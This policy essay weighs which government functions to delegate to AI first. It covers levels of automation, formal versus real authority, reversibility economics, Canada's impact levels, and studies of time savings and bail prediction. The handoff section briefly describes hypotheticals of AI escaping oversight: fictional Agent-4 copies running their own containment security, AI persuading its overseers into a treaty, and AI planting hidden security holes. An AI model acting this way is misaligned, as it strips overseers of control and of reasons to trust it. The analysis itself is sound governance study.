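# Which Governmental Functions to Delegate to AI First

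## What it means to delegate a governmental function to AI

Delegating a governmental function to AI means giving an AI system a task or decision that an official or public body would otherwise handle, under authority that the government can in principle take back. Public bodies have used software for decades to store records and calculate payments. More recently, they have used AI systems to summarise evidence, draft documents and answer citizens' questions, and in a few countries these systems now complete whole transactions. A government that intends to go further has to decide which functions to delegate first. Some writers would begin with functions where mistakes do little harm and officials can easily undo them, while others would begin with those where AI adds the most value. Both approaches require an account of what is being delegated, and a whole "function" is too large a unit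 for that.

### Steps and degrees

Processing a claim for housing benefit, which helps people on low incomes with their rent, involves four steps. Staff collect the tenancy agreement, payslips and details of who lives in the household. They work out how much income counts under the rules and whether the rent exceeds the local ceiling. They then decide whether to pay in full, pay less, refuse or ask for more evidence. Finally, they send the letter and start any payment. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides automated work into the same four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. The paper was written for designers of human-machine systems, who had to decide which functions to automate and how far, and it warns that automation changes human activity rather than merely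 replacing it.

A department can delegate any of these steps and keep the others. Brazil's Alice system, which monitors public purchasing for signs of fraud and error, does the searching and flagging that come before an audit. According to the OECD's survey-based chapter *Adopting and governing AI in government* (2026), Alice analysed nearly 191,000 acquisitions in 2023 and triggered 203 audits, covering contracts worth the equivalent of €4.15 billion. Audit processing fell from 400 days to 8. Delegating only the early steps still shifts some power to the system. If auditors rely on its alerts, they have little reason to examine a purchase that wasn't flagged. Similarly, the official in the housing claim may be the only one who decides, but see only an average income calculated by software. That official may refuse a tenant without learning that the tenant's wages were irregular.

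Each step can also be delegated to a greater or lesser degree. The usual reference is a ten-level scale that Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank published in 1978. At the lowest level the computer offers no help, and at the highest it acts with no human involvement. Four levels in the middle matter most for government, and this is how each would work when a department decides the outcome of a housing claim.

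| Degree | How the claim proceeds | If the official does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| AI suggests (level 4) | The system proposes an award; the official makes the decision and enters it | The claimant waits |
| AI acts after approval (level 5) | The official approves the proposal; the system sends the letter and starts payment | The claimant waits |
| AI acts unless vetoed (level 6) | The system announces the award and pays after, say, five working days | The award takes effect |
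| AI acts and reports (level 7) | The system pays at once and lists the award in a daily report | The award has already taken effect |

The important change is between the second row, where an official must approve each payment, and the third, where the payment goes out unless an official vetoes it. In the first two rows, an inattentive official causes a backlog, which claimants notice and complain about. From the third row on, decisions take effect even if the official never looks at them. The step from approval to veto looks small on paper because a named person can stop the payment in both cases.

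One department may well use several degrees at once. It could let software fetch payroll records and calculate entitlement, reporting each step afterwards, but require approval for the outcome. It might even set different degrees for different outcomes, so that the system pays a full award unless an official objects but can only suggest a refusal. Whether AI should process housing benefit therefore depends on which step and which degree of delegation is meant.

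A well-known weakness of the scale is that its single line from human control to computer control makes every gain in automation look like a loss of human control. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (Shneiderman, 2020) reproduces the scale mainly to criticize it for this, and puts automation and human control on separate axes instead. For example, a modern camera automates a great deal but leaves the photographer in charge, and a surgical robot can give a surgeon finer control than the bare hand. According to Shneiderman, Sheridan himself remarked in 2000 that people had taken the levels much more seriously than he expected.

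The criticism also applies to public offices. Two offices that let AI pay claims and report afterwards are both at level 7, even if one gives its staff the reasons for each award, a way to suspend payments and time to look into unusual cases, while the other only circulates a weekly total. Shneiderman's example of a lack of control is the Boeing 737 MAX, whose designers left an automatic flight-control system out of the manual and did not train pilots to switch it off. A caseworker who does not know that software has removed certain files from the queue is in a similar position, whatever the level. The scale is still useful for recording whether the person or the AI acts first and what happens by default, but it is a poor measure of how much control people retain.

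### Four groups of functions

Government applies these steps and degrees to very different functions, which can usefully be sorted into four groups. Advice is work in which AI analyses, drafts or recommends and a human official is responsible for deciding. One example is the United Kingdom's Parlex, a research assistant that searches parliamentary debates, questions and committee hearings to help officials prepare ministers and refine policy. A case decision is an administrative decision about one person or organisation, such as granting a permit, stopping a benefit or settling the housing claim above. Rulemaking is the process by which an executive agency makes binding general rules under powers given to it by a legislature, such as the formula that fixes how much rent counts towards a claim. Constitutional functions are the powers to make law, judge disputes, command force, or decide who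 holds public power and how others can remove them.

Delegating advice to AI can be riskier than delegating a whole decision, so the order of this list is not a ranking by risk. Suppose an AI system advises a head of government that a missile warning is genuine, and there are ten minutes in which to respond. Suppose another system renews a fishing licence whenever the fee arrives, and no human looks at it. The renewal is a fully automated case decision, but the law leaves no discretion in it, meaning no room to choose between several lawful outcomes, and someone can correct an error with a phone call. Any sensible order would delegate the renewal well before the missile assessment.

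Each group also covers a wide range of tasks. Case decisions run from parking permits to deportations. Rulemaking includes correcting a misprinted fee and setting the legal limit for a poison in drinking water. Advice differs from the other groups because it is a stage of work rather than a subject. It can concern a single claim, a draft regulation or a declaration of war. The stakes of a piece of advice are roughly those of the decision it feeds, reduced by the chance that the recipient would notice an error. How much to reduce them is perhaps the hardest question in the whole field, and the answer depends on an older distinction from economics.

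### Formal and real authority

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over what happens. Shareholders have formal authority over a company's board but limited control of it. A president has real authority over only a small number of the executive branch's decisions. The gap between formal and real authority comes from differences in information. A superior can always reverse a subordinate's choice, but if she knows much less about the matter than he does, and his aims are not too far from hers, she will usually do better to let it stand.

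Suppose, for example, that a team leader in a benefits office must sign 200 AI-prepared decisions a day and has time to study ten. In 180 of the 200, the AI proposes what she would have chosen after reading the whole file. If she picks her ten at random, she can expect to find one bad proposal and sign the other nineteen. She has formal authority over all 200 claims but real authority over only the ten she studies. It is still reasonable for her to sign the other 190, because the AI's proposal is right nine times in ten and she has no better guess about a file she hasn't read. In Aghion and Tirole's model, the uninformed superior likewise approves proposals because overruling them blindly risks a worse outcome.

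If the system improves until only two of the 200 proposals are bad, each file she opens has a one in a hundred chance of containing a bad one, down from one in ten. In the model, she then checks less, because a superior's incentive to investigate rises with her stake in the decision and falls as the subordinate's proposals become more reliable and closer to her own wishes. Better AI therefore reduces errors but also weakens the incentive to check, so real authority can shift without anyone amending a statute or issuing an instruction.

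Aghion and Tirole identified conditions under which a superior loses control over decisions. One is overload, because a superior with many subordinates has little attention for each. Another is urgency, because a superior who must decide quickly investigates less and is more likely to approve a recommendation without scrutiny. Both conditions are common in government, and both are among the usual reasons for bringing in AI. How often officials approve AI recommendations unread is an empirical question that cannot be answered from Aghion and Tirole's model.

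The paper also describes contingent delegation, an arrangement between keeping formal authority and giving it away. The subordinate may start without permission, and the superior can stop the work later at some cost. She then intervenes only when the loss from leaving the work alone exceeds the cost of reversing it, and tolerates smaller losses that she would have prevented if he had needed her consent first. "AI acts and reports" is an arrangement of this kind. If recovering an overpaid benefit costs the department £150 in staff time, it will rationally ignore overpayments of £100, and the system's choices will stand in those cases even though the department kept the right to correct them.

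The economic case for giving formal authority to AI is weaker than the case for giving it to a person. Aghion and Tirole found two main benefits in giving up formal authority. A subordinate whom nobody can overrule works harder to inform himself, and he may accept the job on easier terms. Software needs neither incentive. The remaining benefit is relief for a superior whose attention is scarce, but a department can get much of that relief while keeping the right to overrule. Aghion and Tirole's model is less reassuring about real authority, which a busy department can lose even if it keeps its formal powers.

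### Decision handoff and trust handoff

In March 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the forecasting scenario *AI 2027*, distinguished two kinds of handoff to AI, and *Three thoughts on civilisational handoff* has since adopted his terms. In a decision handoff, AI makes decisions autonomously, or makes them in practice because the human in charge accepts whatever it recommends. The second case is close to what economists would call real authority without formal authority. In a trust handoff, AI holds a position from which it could do serious harm if it chose to, so people depend on it not to.

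Kokotajlo gave a small and a large example of both trust handoffs and decision handoffs. In the small trust handoff, a programmer lets an AI system write most of a codebase, knowing that it could have planted security holes he would never find. The large one comes from *AI 2027*, in which thousands of copies of the fictional Agent-4 help design their own successor and run the network security meant to contain them. In the small decision handoff, the programmer accepts every suggestion with a keystroke unless it is obviously absurd. In the large one, a committee nominally commands an army of superintelligent systems, which negotiate a treaty with their Chinese counterparts. The committee doesn't object, because each time it objected before, the AI patiently persuaded it that it was wrong.

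An ordinary ministry can have either kind of delegation without the other. A system that only drafts letters but has permission to write to the payments database makes no decisions, yet the ministry is trusting it, because it could corrupt every claimant's record. A system that settles library card applications on its own does make decisions, but could do little damage even if it tried. Kokotajlo kept the two kinds apart because each calls for a different sort of confidence. He compared this to a charity's board choosing a chief executive. A candidate may be honest and ready to leave when the board says so, yet have a taste for risk that would take the charity somewhere the board never wanted to go. In the same way, an AI system might never deceive a minister and still weigh cost against fairness differently from the public the minister answers to, so evidence that a system is obedient does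 not settle whether it should make decisions.

A commenter on the proposal, writing as Onni, called both categories "slippery" and objected to treating a spectrum as a yes-or-no event. Onni noted that a company's employees could destroy it tomorrow if they all agreed to, yet hardly anyone would say that the shareholders had "handed off trust" to them. Onni also argued that without a line between handoff and its absence, nobody can show that a prediction of handoff by a certain date was wrong, and that it might be better to ask how much oversight there is and whether power sits with one AI system or with several that compete. Kokotajlo agreed that the concepts would be more useful if they were easier to measure, but denied that they were unfalsifiable. Another commenter questioned the boundary between advice and decision, suggesting that a president who personally makes every decision, but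 relies on briefings written by an AI system, may have handed off decisions without appearing to.

The objection has more force against predictions about whole societies than against assessments of a single function. A benefits agency can list which databases a system may alter, estimate the most money it could misdirect before anyone noticed, and check whether officials catch bad recommendations. None of these measures marks the exact point at which handoff occurs, but an agency comparing two candidates for delegation only needs to know which exposes it to more risk. Real authority is similarly hard to measure, as Aghion and Tirole acknowledged. One can count how often superiors overrule their subordinates, but a subordinate who expects a refusal may never make the proposal.

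Handoff need not be final. *Three thoughts on civilisational handoff* argues that AI systems might later return decisions to humans, and that this is likely enough that people should maintain their own decision-making institutions in the meantime. The advice concerns civilisation as a whole, but it also applies to a benefits office. A legal power to take claims back from the software is of little use if no caseworkers are left who can assess them.

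### Where governments stood in late 2026

Most governments have begun with internal work. The OECD found that 31 of 36 member countries (86%) used AI in internal processes and 27 (75%) in public services, against 13 (36%) in policymaking and 12 (33%) in oversight and accountability. It attributes the gap partly to AI being easier to apply to structured tasks, such as classifying documents, and partly to the higher stakes and more contestable judgements in policy work. These figures count countries with at least one use, so they don't measure how much work AI does. The survey covered 2023 and 2024, and practice has probably changed since. Neither the United States nor Germany took part. Fewer countries had controls than used AI, with 14 of the 36 requiring a risk assessment before deployment and 11 conducting audits afterwards.

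The larger change since then is in the kind of system. In the OECD's *Governing with agentic AI* (September 2026), a working group of government officials describes a shift from tools that answer questions and support decisions to systems that act. They use "agentic AI" to mean several coordinated AI agents that break a task into parts and pursue complex objectives over extended periods with little supervision. A person sets the goal and the boundaries but no longer directs each step. In the housing claim, an older assistant would summarise the file when an official asked. An agentic system could request the missing payslip, query the land registry, calculate the award and prepare the payment, choosing the order itself. Delegation then covers carrying out decisions as well as analysis, including many small choices that nobody had thought of as decisions. The officials, who stress that they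 do not speak for the OECD, agree that capabilities are developing faster than the arrangements for governing them.

Some public services already work this way or are heading there. In *We need “semantic” alignment on AI government agents*, Parazzoli and Monge (2026) cite Ukraine's Diia.AI, which carries out government services through a chat window; Abu Dhabi's TAMM, which is building conversational access to procedures that cross several agencies; and Estonia's digital assistant Bürokratt. They also criticize the field's vocabulary as confused, citing a review of 91 highly cited papers on AI in government, most of which never specified the system they studied. The word "agent" on a ministry's website is therefore weak evidence of which steps the ministry has delegated, or to what degree.

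The OECD's *Putting agentic AI systems to work*, also from September 2026, draws on interviews with practitioners in 25 organisations across 11 countries, including AI developers, companies and public bodies. None reported giving agents unrestricted autonomy. Many let an agent work alone up to a fixed checkpoint, where a person must review or approve before it continues, which applies the "acts after approval" degree at selected moments. The sample is small and only partly governmental, and organisations may overstate their own caution. A checkpoint also offers little protection if the reviewer has 200 files to sign. The interviews show that these organisations have chosen to begin with structured tasks whose results someone can validate, and where the consequences of an error are limited or reversible.

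## Starting with what can be undone and harms least

Some organisations begin with structured tasks whose errors can be corrected, and governments can apply the same principle more widely. Governments should first delegate functions where failures would do little harm and officials could reverse them, and delegate more only as they learn how the system performs. Ordinary caution supports this order, as does a calculation from environmental economics that holds even for a government that does not mind taking risks.

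### The value of being able to stop

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered whether to develop a wilderness when the value of preserving it is uncertain. Development can be postponed but not undone, so leaving the land wild for now has an extra value, because the planner may learn more and can still act on it. Economists call this quasi-option value, and Claude Henry arrived at a similar result in the same year. According to the OECD, quasi-option value requires uncertainty, irreversibility and an opportunity to learn more.

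An invented example shows how the idea applies to AI. An agency is deciding whether to delegate a function to an AI system for two years. The system has a 0.7 probability of being good, with a net benefit of 10 a year, and a 0.3 probability of being bad, with a net loss of 20 a year. The agency cannot tell which beforehand, but will know after the first year. The expected value of a single year is 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1.

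| Choice | Year 1 | Year 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commit irreversibly for both years | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Wait a year while the truth emerges elsewhere | 0 | 7 | 7 |
| Wait a year and learn nothing | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Run a trial that the agency can stop | 1 | 7 | 8 |

The expected value is 7 in every case where the agency knows before the second year whether the system is good and is free to act on that knowledge, because it then delegates only if the system is good (0.7 × 10). An ordinary cost-benefit comparison would approve the irreversible commitment, since its expected value is positive, yet waiting is worth 5 more. Traeger (2014), in *On option values in environmental and resource economics*, explains that quasi-option value is the value of learning given that one waits, which here is 7 − 1, or 6. The advantage of waiting over committing is one point smaller because the agency that waits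 gives up the first year's expected benefit.

The reversible trial is the best choice only under conditions that real trials often fail to meet. Suppose a bad system would lose 30 points in its first year instead of 20. The first year then has an expected value of −2, the trial is worth 5, and the agency should wait for evidence from elsewhere. Being able to stop prevents the second year's loss but not the first year's, which is why the principle includes low harm as well as reversibility. Stopping may also cause losses of its own. Each point lost in shutting down a bad system lowers the value of the trial by 0.3, and once that loss reaches 20 points, the agency does no better by stopping than by carrying on.

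Learning from the trial matters just as much. If the agency fails to notice half of all bad systems, the trial is worth 5, and if it never notices one, the trial is worth 2. A trial that nobody evaluates is therefore worth no more than an irreversible commitment. Waiting, similarly, helps only if someone else tries the system and publishes the results. If every agency waits for the others, they all get the outcome in the third row of the table.

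No agency will know its probabilities this precisely, and a year's experience seldom removes the uncertainty, particularly if the supplier replaces the underlying model halfway through. The example still shows what an agency has to find out before it calls a delegation reversible.

### Decisions, harms and delegations

In the example, stopping was a single act. In a real agency, officials may be able to undo some but not all of the following: the individual decision, the harm it has caused, and the delegation itself. Suppose software wrongly ends a tenant's housing benefit in March, and in June an official notices, restores the award and pays the arrears. That reverses the decision completely. If the tenant borrowed to cover the rent, the department can undo most of the harm by paying the interest as well. If the landlord evicted the family in May, paying the arrears will not give them back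 their home. Separately, the department may or may not still be able to undo the delegation by taking all such claims back from the software.

An AI system can be easy to withdraw but make decisions that are hard to undo, or the reverse. A ministry can withdraw a system that recommends deportations by the next morning, and a court can quash a deportation order, but neither can undo what happened to the person abroad. When a system sorts incoming post, staff can correct each mistake in a minute and few mistakes hurt anyone, but after ten years there may be nobody in the building who knows which unit handles what. That could make the system hard to withdraw, which a department would overlook if it considered only individual decisions.

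Many wrong decisions may also stand even when people have a right to appeal them. Suppose a system wrongly refuses 1,000 claims, and every claimant can appeal. If 300 appeal and 270 succeed, only 27% of the errors are reversed. Claimants who never learn that they were entitled to more will not appeal. An agency therefore needs to estimate how many errors its staff will correct, how soon, and who bears the loss in the meantime.

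In the two-year example, correcting decisions and compensating people reduce the loss in the first year, and being able to withdraw the delegation prevents a loss in the second.

### How a delegation becomes permanent

Delegations tend to become harder to withdraw over time. Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, analyse AI as a new case of the problem of delegating to an agent that the principal cannot fully observe. In the standard theory, the principal sets the terms and can end the arrangement. A government that has replaced its experts with AI is less free to do so, because it can no longer do the work itself and has already spent the money. It may have to keep a system that performs badly or that the public has turned against.

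Staff cuts are the most direct reason that delegation becomes hard to reverse. Much of the financial case for automating a service usually rests on employing fewer people, but those people are the ones who could take the work back. Suppose a department dismisses 60 assessors and it takes 18 months to train a new one. If the department then discovers a serious fault in the system, it must keep using the system for 18 months, stop paying claims, or pay them without assessment.

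Keeping a few officials to review the AI's proposals does not preserve the ability to produce them. Because the AI has already gathered the evidence and narrowed the options, a reviewer gets practice in judging an answer, but not in noticing that a document is missing, working out what the options are, or choosing between them under pressure. Her judgement also came from years of doing the work herself, which a reviewer who joins after the change will never have done. Managers may not notice the loss, since her comments can look sound long after she has lost the ability to write the assessment. If the AI performs well, they will have no occasion to test whether she still can, and they will have a good reason to cut her post.

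This argument is based on how people acquire skill. It doesn't measure how quickly benefits offices lose it, which probably varies a great deal between tasks. A department can slow the loss by having staff handle some claims entirely without AI. If it handles 200,000 claims a year, sets aside 5% of them, and each costs £27 more to process by hand, this costs £270,000 a year. The department should regard that as the price of being able to stop using AI, an ability that accounted for 6 of the trial's 8 points in the two-year example.

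A department can become dependent on a supplier even if it keeps its staff. Its records may be in a format that only one company's software can read, or the company may not let it inspect the model. Wuttke and colleagues point out that standard tools and shared infrastructure also weaken a government's bargaining position. The department may still have a legal right to end the contract, but the supplier knows how much leaving would cost.

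Losing civil servants also means losing people who could slow or refuse an order. Schneier and Sanders (2025) wrote *It's Time to Worry About DOGE's AI Plans* when the Department of Government Efficiency, Elon Musk's cost-cutting group in the US government, had reportedly begun running sensitive government data through AI programs. They argue that presidential orders often have little effect until public servants change what they do, and that their number and continuity act as "ballast". Replacing an AI system or rewriting its instructions is far easier than replacing tens of thousands of people, and a single changed prompt could redirect a welfare programme to favour one group over another.

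Their argument complicates the principle. Software that someone can change in a minute makes faults easy to reverse, but it also lets one person redirect an entire agency before anybody objects. Replacing staff with software is harder to undo, because a later government that wants its civil service back has to recruit it from scratch. Schneier and Sanders accept that quick changes could also help newly elected leaders do what voters asked of them. Human staff are an imperfect safeguard too. Officials have carried out plenty of unlawful orders, and a public log of changes to the software's instructions might expose an abuse that quiet pressure on staff would hide. An agency should therefore ask how easily someone can change the system, who can do so, and who would find out.

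### Failure by success

Wuttke and colleagues expect dependence to develop because early delegations go well. Faster and cheaper services win public support, and governments respond by delegating more. People notice only later that officials cannot assess the system's decisions, that citizens cannot easily challenge those decisions and that the government cannot do without the system. The researchers call this "failure by success". A government that starts with easy, reversible functions is especially exposed to it, because those functions are the most likely to go well.

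A pre-registered survey experiment in the United Kingdom tested the public side of this argument. The analysis covered 1,198 people recruited through the online panel Prolific, with quotas for sex, age and political affiliation. Each participant read three short scenarios, one each about tax returns, welfare claims and bail, for a total of 3,594 responses. A scenario described either human officials doing the work, with their delays and mistakes, or an AI system doing it faster and more cheaply. Some of the AI scenarios added a paragraph about dependence on the system, the difficulty of challenging it or the opacity of its decisions. After each scenario, participants rated their trust in government and their sense of losing control on scales from 1 to 7.

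When the scenario mentioned only benefits, AI raised trust from 3.21, the level for human officials, to 3.71, but it also raised the sense of lost control from 4.14 to about 4.5. Adding the paragraph on dependence lowered trust to about 2.7, half a point below the level for human officials, and raised the sense of lost control to 5.43. The paragraphs on challenge and opacity had effects of similar size. Depending on which of the three warnings they read, 65.6% to 70.5% of participants wanted the state to use less AI.

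The loss of control appeared in all three policy areas, but the effect on trust varied between them. For welfare claims, the dependence scenario lowered trust by only 0.24 points, which was not reliably distinguishable from zero. The human alternative was slowest in this area, with waits of four to six weeks, but the experiment does not show whether the delays explain the smaller drop.

The results are good evidence that people dislike dependence when it is described to them, but weaker evidence about reversibility itself. In the dependence scenarios for tax and welfare, the agency had already laid off its experts, systematic errors had occurred and nobody could find the cause, so participants may have been reacting to the errors. No scenario described an agency that used AI and kept its staff. A government would need that comparison to learn whether keeping the ability to reverse a delegation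 also preserves trust. The cases were hypothetical and the sample was not random. The experiment also compared responses to different scenarios at one time, so it does not show early success turning into later failure.

### Canada's impact levels

Canada has applied a version of the principle since April 2019. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* sorts systems that make or support administrative decisions into four levels, and the safeguards increase with the level. The table gives the main requirements of the 2023 version, which the government has since amended.

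| Level | Typical effects of the decisions | Who decides | Outside experts who review the system | Staff training | Approval to operate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | Little or none; reversible and brief | AI may decide alone | None | None | None |
| II | Moderate; likely reversible and short-term | AI may decide alone | At least one | Documentation | None |
| III | High; hard to reverse and ongoing | A human makes the final decision | At least one | Documentation and courses | Deputy head of the department |
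| IV | Very high; irreversible and perpetual | A human makes the final decision | At least two | Recurring courses, with proof of completion | Treasury Board |

A published Government of Canada assessment rates a system that prioritises claims at Level I. Public Services and Procurement Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment (AIA)* rates an AI assistant for clearing a backlog of pay cases at Level II. The first case shows that a rating depends heavily on what an agency counts as an effect. Staff can move a claim back up the queue at any time, but the claimant's rent may fall due before then.

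Departments determine a system's level under the *Directive* with the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*. Its May 2026 version contains 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points. A score of up to 25% gives Level I, up to 50% Level II, up to 75% Level III, and anything higher Level IV. Another 41 questions cover safeguards, and a department that earns at least 80% of the points for these may deduct 15% from its risk score. A project with 90 risk points scores 53%, which is Level III, but the deduction lowers its score to 45%, which is Level II. Good documentation and consultation can therefore move a system from Level III, where a person must make the final decision, to Level II, where the system may decide alone.

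An earlier version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's page on the tool distinguished the levels by how reversible and how lasting the effects were. In the current version, these are one consideration among several. All the questions about impact, including those on rights, health and reversibility, total 52 points, fewer than the 55 for questions about data. A system with the worst answer to every impact question and no points elsewhere would score 31%, which is Level II. Adding up points therefore allows a low score on data or project design to offset an effect that nobody can undo. A system with no points elsewhere is unlikely to exist, since a decision with grave effects will usually also involve sensitive personal data.

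The rule for unknown answers is harder to defend. A department that does not know the answer to a question must select the option with the lowest score, so an unknown risk counts as a small one. Quasi-option value implies the opposite, because uncertainty about an irreversible effect makes it worth waiting.

Canada's levels also focus on decisions and their effects on clients, and much less on whether a department could withdraw the delegation. At Level I, where AI may decide alone and staff are most likely to lose practice, the 2023 text required neither training nor a plan for continuing the service if the system became unavailable. It required such plans only at higher levels. A consultation draft, the Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), omitted them as a separate requirement, though it proposed training at every level. Protection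 against suppliers is stronger. Under the 2023 text, a department using proprietary software must obtain and keep every released version, and the government retains the right to test the system and bring in outside auditors.

The *Directive* offers a way to rank case decisions, but not advice to ministers or the constitutional functions. According to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, it applies to systems that contribute to an administrative decision at any stage, even if they only summarise a file for the official who decides. It does not cover national security systems or systems that support policy decisions, although the guide encourages departments to follow the rules for both where they can.

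### Small harms in large numbers

One objection to the principle is that small harms can add up to a serious one. Suppose a system makes three million decisions a year, gets 2% of them wrong, and each error costs someone £40. Each error looks trivial and easy to correct, but together they cost people £2.4 million a year. Software also tends to repeat a mistake. Three hundred caseworkers will misread a rule in different ways, and some will read it correctly, but a single system may apply the same error to every case, as Australia's Robodebt scheme did when it calculated welfare debts from averaged income. Small errors may also last longer than large ones, because few people will spend a day appealing over £40.

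The best reply is to measure the harm of the whole delegation, including everything that goes wrong before someone stops it. In the two-year example, the loss of 20 was the system's total for a year, not the loss from one mistake. This total depends as much on the number of cases and the speed of detection as on the harm per case. The system above makes about 1,150 errors a week. An agency that finds the fault within a week has £46,000 to repay, and one that starts with a few thousand cases has less. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat suggests reviewing an assessment more often when a service handles high volumes or affects many clients.

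The reply succeeds only if the agency looks for errors itself. When each victim has lost too little to complain, the agency has to check a random sample of decisions, including those nobody disputed. Without such checks, a high-volume function with small stakes per case should not be among the first delegated to AI.

### Easy tasks and hard ones

Another objection is that success on easy tasks may be weak evidence of how a system will do on hard ones. The functions delegated first tend to have clear rules, complete files and verifiable answers, while decisions about whether to remove a child from a violent home have none of these. A system might renew 100,000 parking permits without a mistake, and its owners would still know almost nothing about how it would judge a parent. Starting with easy tasks can even do harm if ministers take the permit results as evidence that the system is ready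 for harder decisions, and officials who have seen few errors stop looking for them.

In terms of quasi-option value, the objection is that a trial has value only for the decisions it informs. If a permit trial provides no information about child protection, the agency faces the same odds there as before. The principle therefore cannot justify moving a system from one function to the next because of its record, and each extension needs its own trial. Canada's rules are partly consistent with this. The Government of Canada treats applying a system to different clients or a different service as a significant modification, and the department must then complete a new assessment.

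Agencies can also learn how AI performs on hard tasks without delegating them. A child protection service could run a system on current cases for a year without showing social workers its conclusions, then compare both sets of judgements with what later happened to the families. The comparison would be incomplete, because nobody can know what would have happened to a removed child who had stayed at home, and it would not show how social workers behave once they can see the system's advice. But it would provide evidence about the system's performance on child protection cases, at little risk to the families, while the agency delegates only the permits.

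Knowledge of the agency itself does carry over from easy tasks to harder ones. A year of automated permits can show an agency whether its staff notice faults, whether appeals reach someone with the power to act, and whether it can switch the system off and issue permits by hand the next day. An agency that fails at this with parking permits has reason to doubt its readiness for harder work, even if it has learned nothing about the AI. For a few functions, such as judging whether a missile warning is genuine, no trial with real consequences is reversible, and rehearsals may differ from the real event in ways nobody can foresee. The principle puts those functions last but cannot establish when the evidence would be good enough to delegate them.

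## Starting where AI adds the most value

The functions that are safest to delegate may be ones where AI makes little difference. For example, a tenant who has waited six weeks for a housing benefit decision gains almost nothing when software sorts the department's post. The other main ordering principle is to begin where AI would add the most value, and to accept more risk where the gain is large enough.

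AI can add value by saving staff time, making better decisions, or making decisions that people could not make soon enough to be useful. A government that ranked its functions by each of these would get three different lists.

| Source of value | What a government would estimate | A likely first function |
|---|---|---|
| Staff time saved | Minutes saved per case, times the number of cases | Driving licences |
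| Better decisions | Errors avoided, times the harm each one does | Bail |
| Decisions made in time | Losses that occur before a person can respond | Blocking an intruder on a government network |

### Staff time

*AI for bureaucratic productivity*, a study from the Alan Turing Institute, the United Kingdom's national institute for data science and AI, shows how a government might look for time savings. Straub, Hashem and colleagues (2024) started from a list, kept by civil servants, of 377 central government services and picked out 201 in which someone has to make an administrative decision, such as whether to issue a passport. The rest included services that only provide information, which software already handles.

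They then estimated how often people used each service. Official counts after 2017 were missing, and they found figures for only 118 of the 377 services. For the others, they estimated the number of transactions from the type of service and the visits to its web page. The total came to about 965 million transactions a year, of which more than 600 million were checks on whether a vehicle is taxed. The 201 decision-based services accounted for 143 million. Only 99 million of the 965 million transactions were estimated from web traffic, but these could make up a large part of the 143 million.

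To score a service, a researcher read its web page and guidance, inferred what staff would have to do, and matched those steps to a standard international list of 193 tasks. Following earlier work in labour economics, the team classed repetitive, rule-bound tasks as routine and assumed that these are the easiest to automate. The score is the share of a service's tasks that are routine, so a service with six routine tasks out of eight scores 0.75, the threshold for "highly automatable". Of the 201 services, 149 reached that threshold, and they handled 84% of the 143 million transactions.

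Driving and education came near the top of the ranking, and benefits, childcare and national security near the bottom. All 20 services of the two driving agencies passed the threshold, while appeals against visa decisions were among the least automatable. A government that wanted to save staff time would therefore begin with driving licences, where most errors are also easier to correct than errors about visas. The functions that would save the most staff time are often also the safer ones to automate. But some mistakes in these functions can still do serious harm, since a lorry driver whose renewal fails by mistake may lose his job.

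The study's best-known figure is that saving one minute on each highly automatable transaction would free about 2 million hours a year, or 1,200 years of full-time work. The one-minute saving is illustrative and was not measured. Even if it is right, 1,200 people are only about 0.24% of the roughly 500,000 civil servants in the study. The researchers also did most of the work without the departments' involvement, and could not tell how many of the tasks were already automated. If an agency has largely automated its licence renewals, they may score high even though AI could save little more time on them.

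The ranking is also dated because the share of routine tasks is now a weaker guide to what AI can do. Straub and colleagues judged that generative AI had medium potential in 14 of 20 low-scoring services and high potential in one, so even in 2024 a low share of routine tasks did not rule AI out. Models have improved greatly since then. The share of routine tasks may still indicate how easily an official could check AI's output.

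Later trials measured the time savings that the Turing study had assumed, though mostly for general office work. In late 2024, the UK's Government Digital Service gave 20,000 officials Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant for documents and email. It reported in June 2025 that, by their own estimates, they saved an average of 26 minutes a day. An evaluation at the Department for Work and Pensions, published in 2026, compared users with colleagues who had no licence and estimated a saving of 19 minutes a day. The Department for Business and Trade's 2025 evaluation found no robust evidence that the time saved had raised productivity. Twenty minutes scattered through a day may not be enough to take on another case. In a small set of observed tasks, the department's staff wrote summaries faster and better with Copilot but analysed spreadsheets more slowly and less accurately.

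### Better decisions

*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Jon Kleinberg and colleagues, 2018) found a large possible gain from using AI in bail decisions, which a ranking by staff time would probably leave out because a hearing often lasts only a few minutes. The study covered about 758,000 defendants in New York City, where judges decide whether a person awaits trial at home or in jail. State law told judges to consider the risk that the defendant would not return to court. The researchers trained an algorithm to predict that risk from the defendant's current charge, criminal record and age.

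Testing the algorithm against the judges was difficult because court records show only what released defendants did, not whether jailed defendants would have come back to court. The researchers relied on the courts' practice of assigning cases more or less at random to judges, some of whom were stricter than others. They took the defendants whom lenient judges had released and let the algorithm choose which of them to jail until its jailing rate matched that of a stricter judge. Since all these defendants had been released, the researchers knew how they had behaved and could compare the algorithm's choices with the stricter judge's results.

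The algorithm did better than the judges. In a broader simulation, it could have cut failures to appear by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or cut the number jailed by up to 41.9% without increasing failures to appear. Judges had released nearly half of the defendants whom the algorithm placed in the riskiest 1%, and more than half of those released did not return to court.

These gains come from a function that a cautious government would delegate close to last. A person whom a court wrongly jails can lose a job or a home, and one whom it wrongly releases may hurt somebody. These harms are the reason for caution, but they also make the possible benefit large. Suppose AI prevents 20,000 errors a year in parking permits, at £20 each, and 1,000 errors in bail, at £10,000 each. Preventing the permit errors saves £400,000, and preventing the bail errors saves £10 million. But if the system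 made 1,000 more bail errors than the judges, it would add £10 million in costs.

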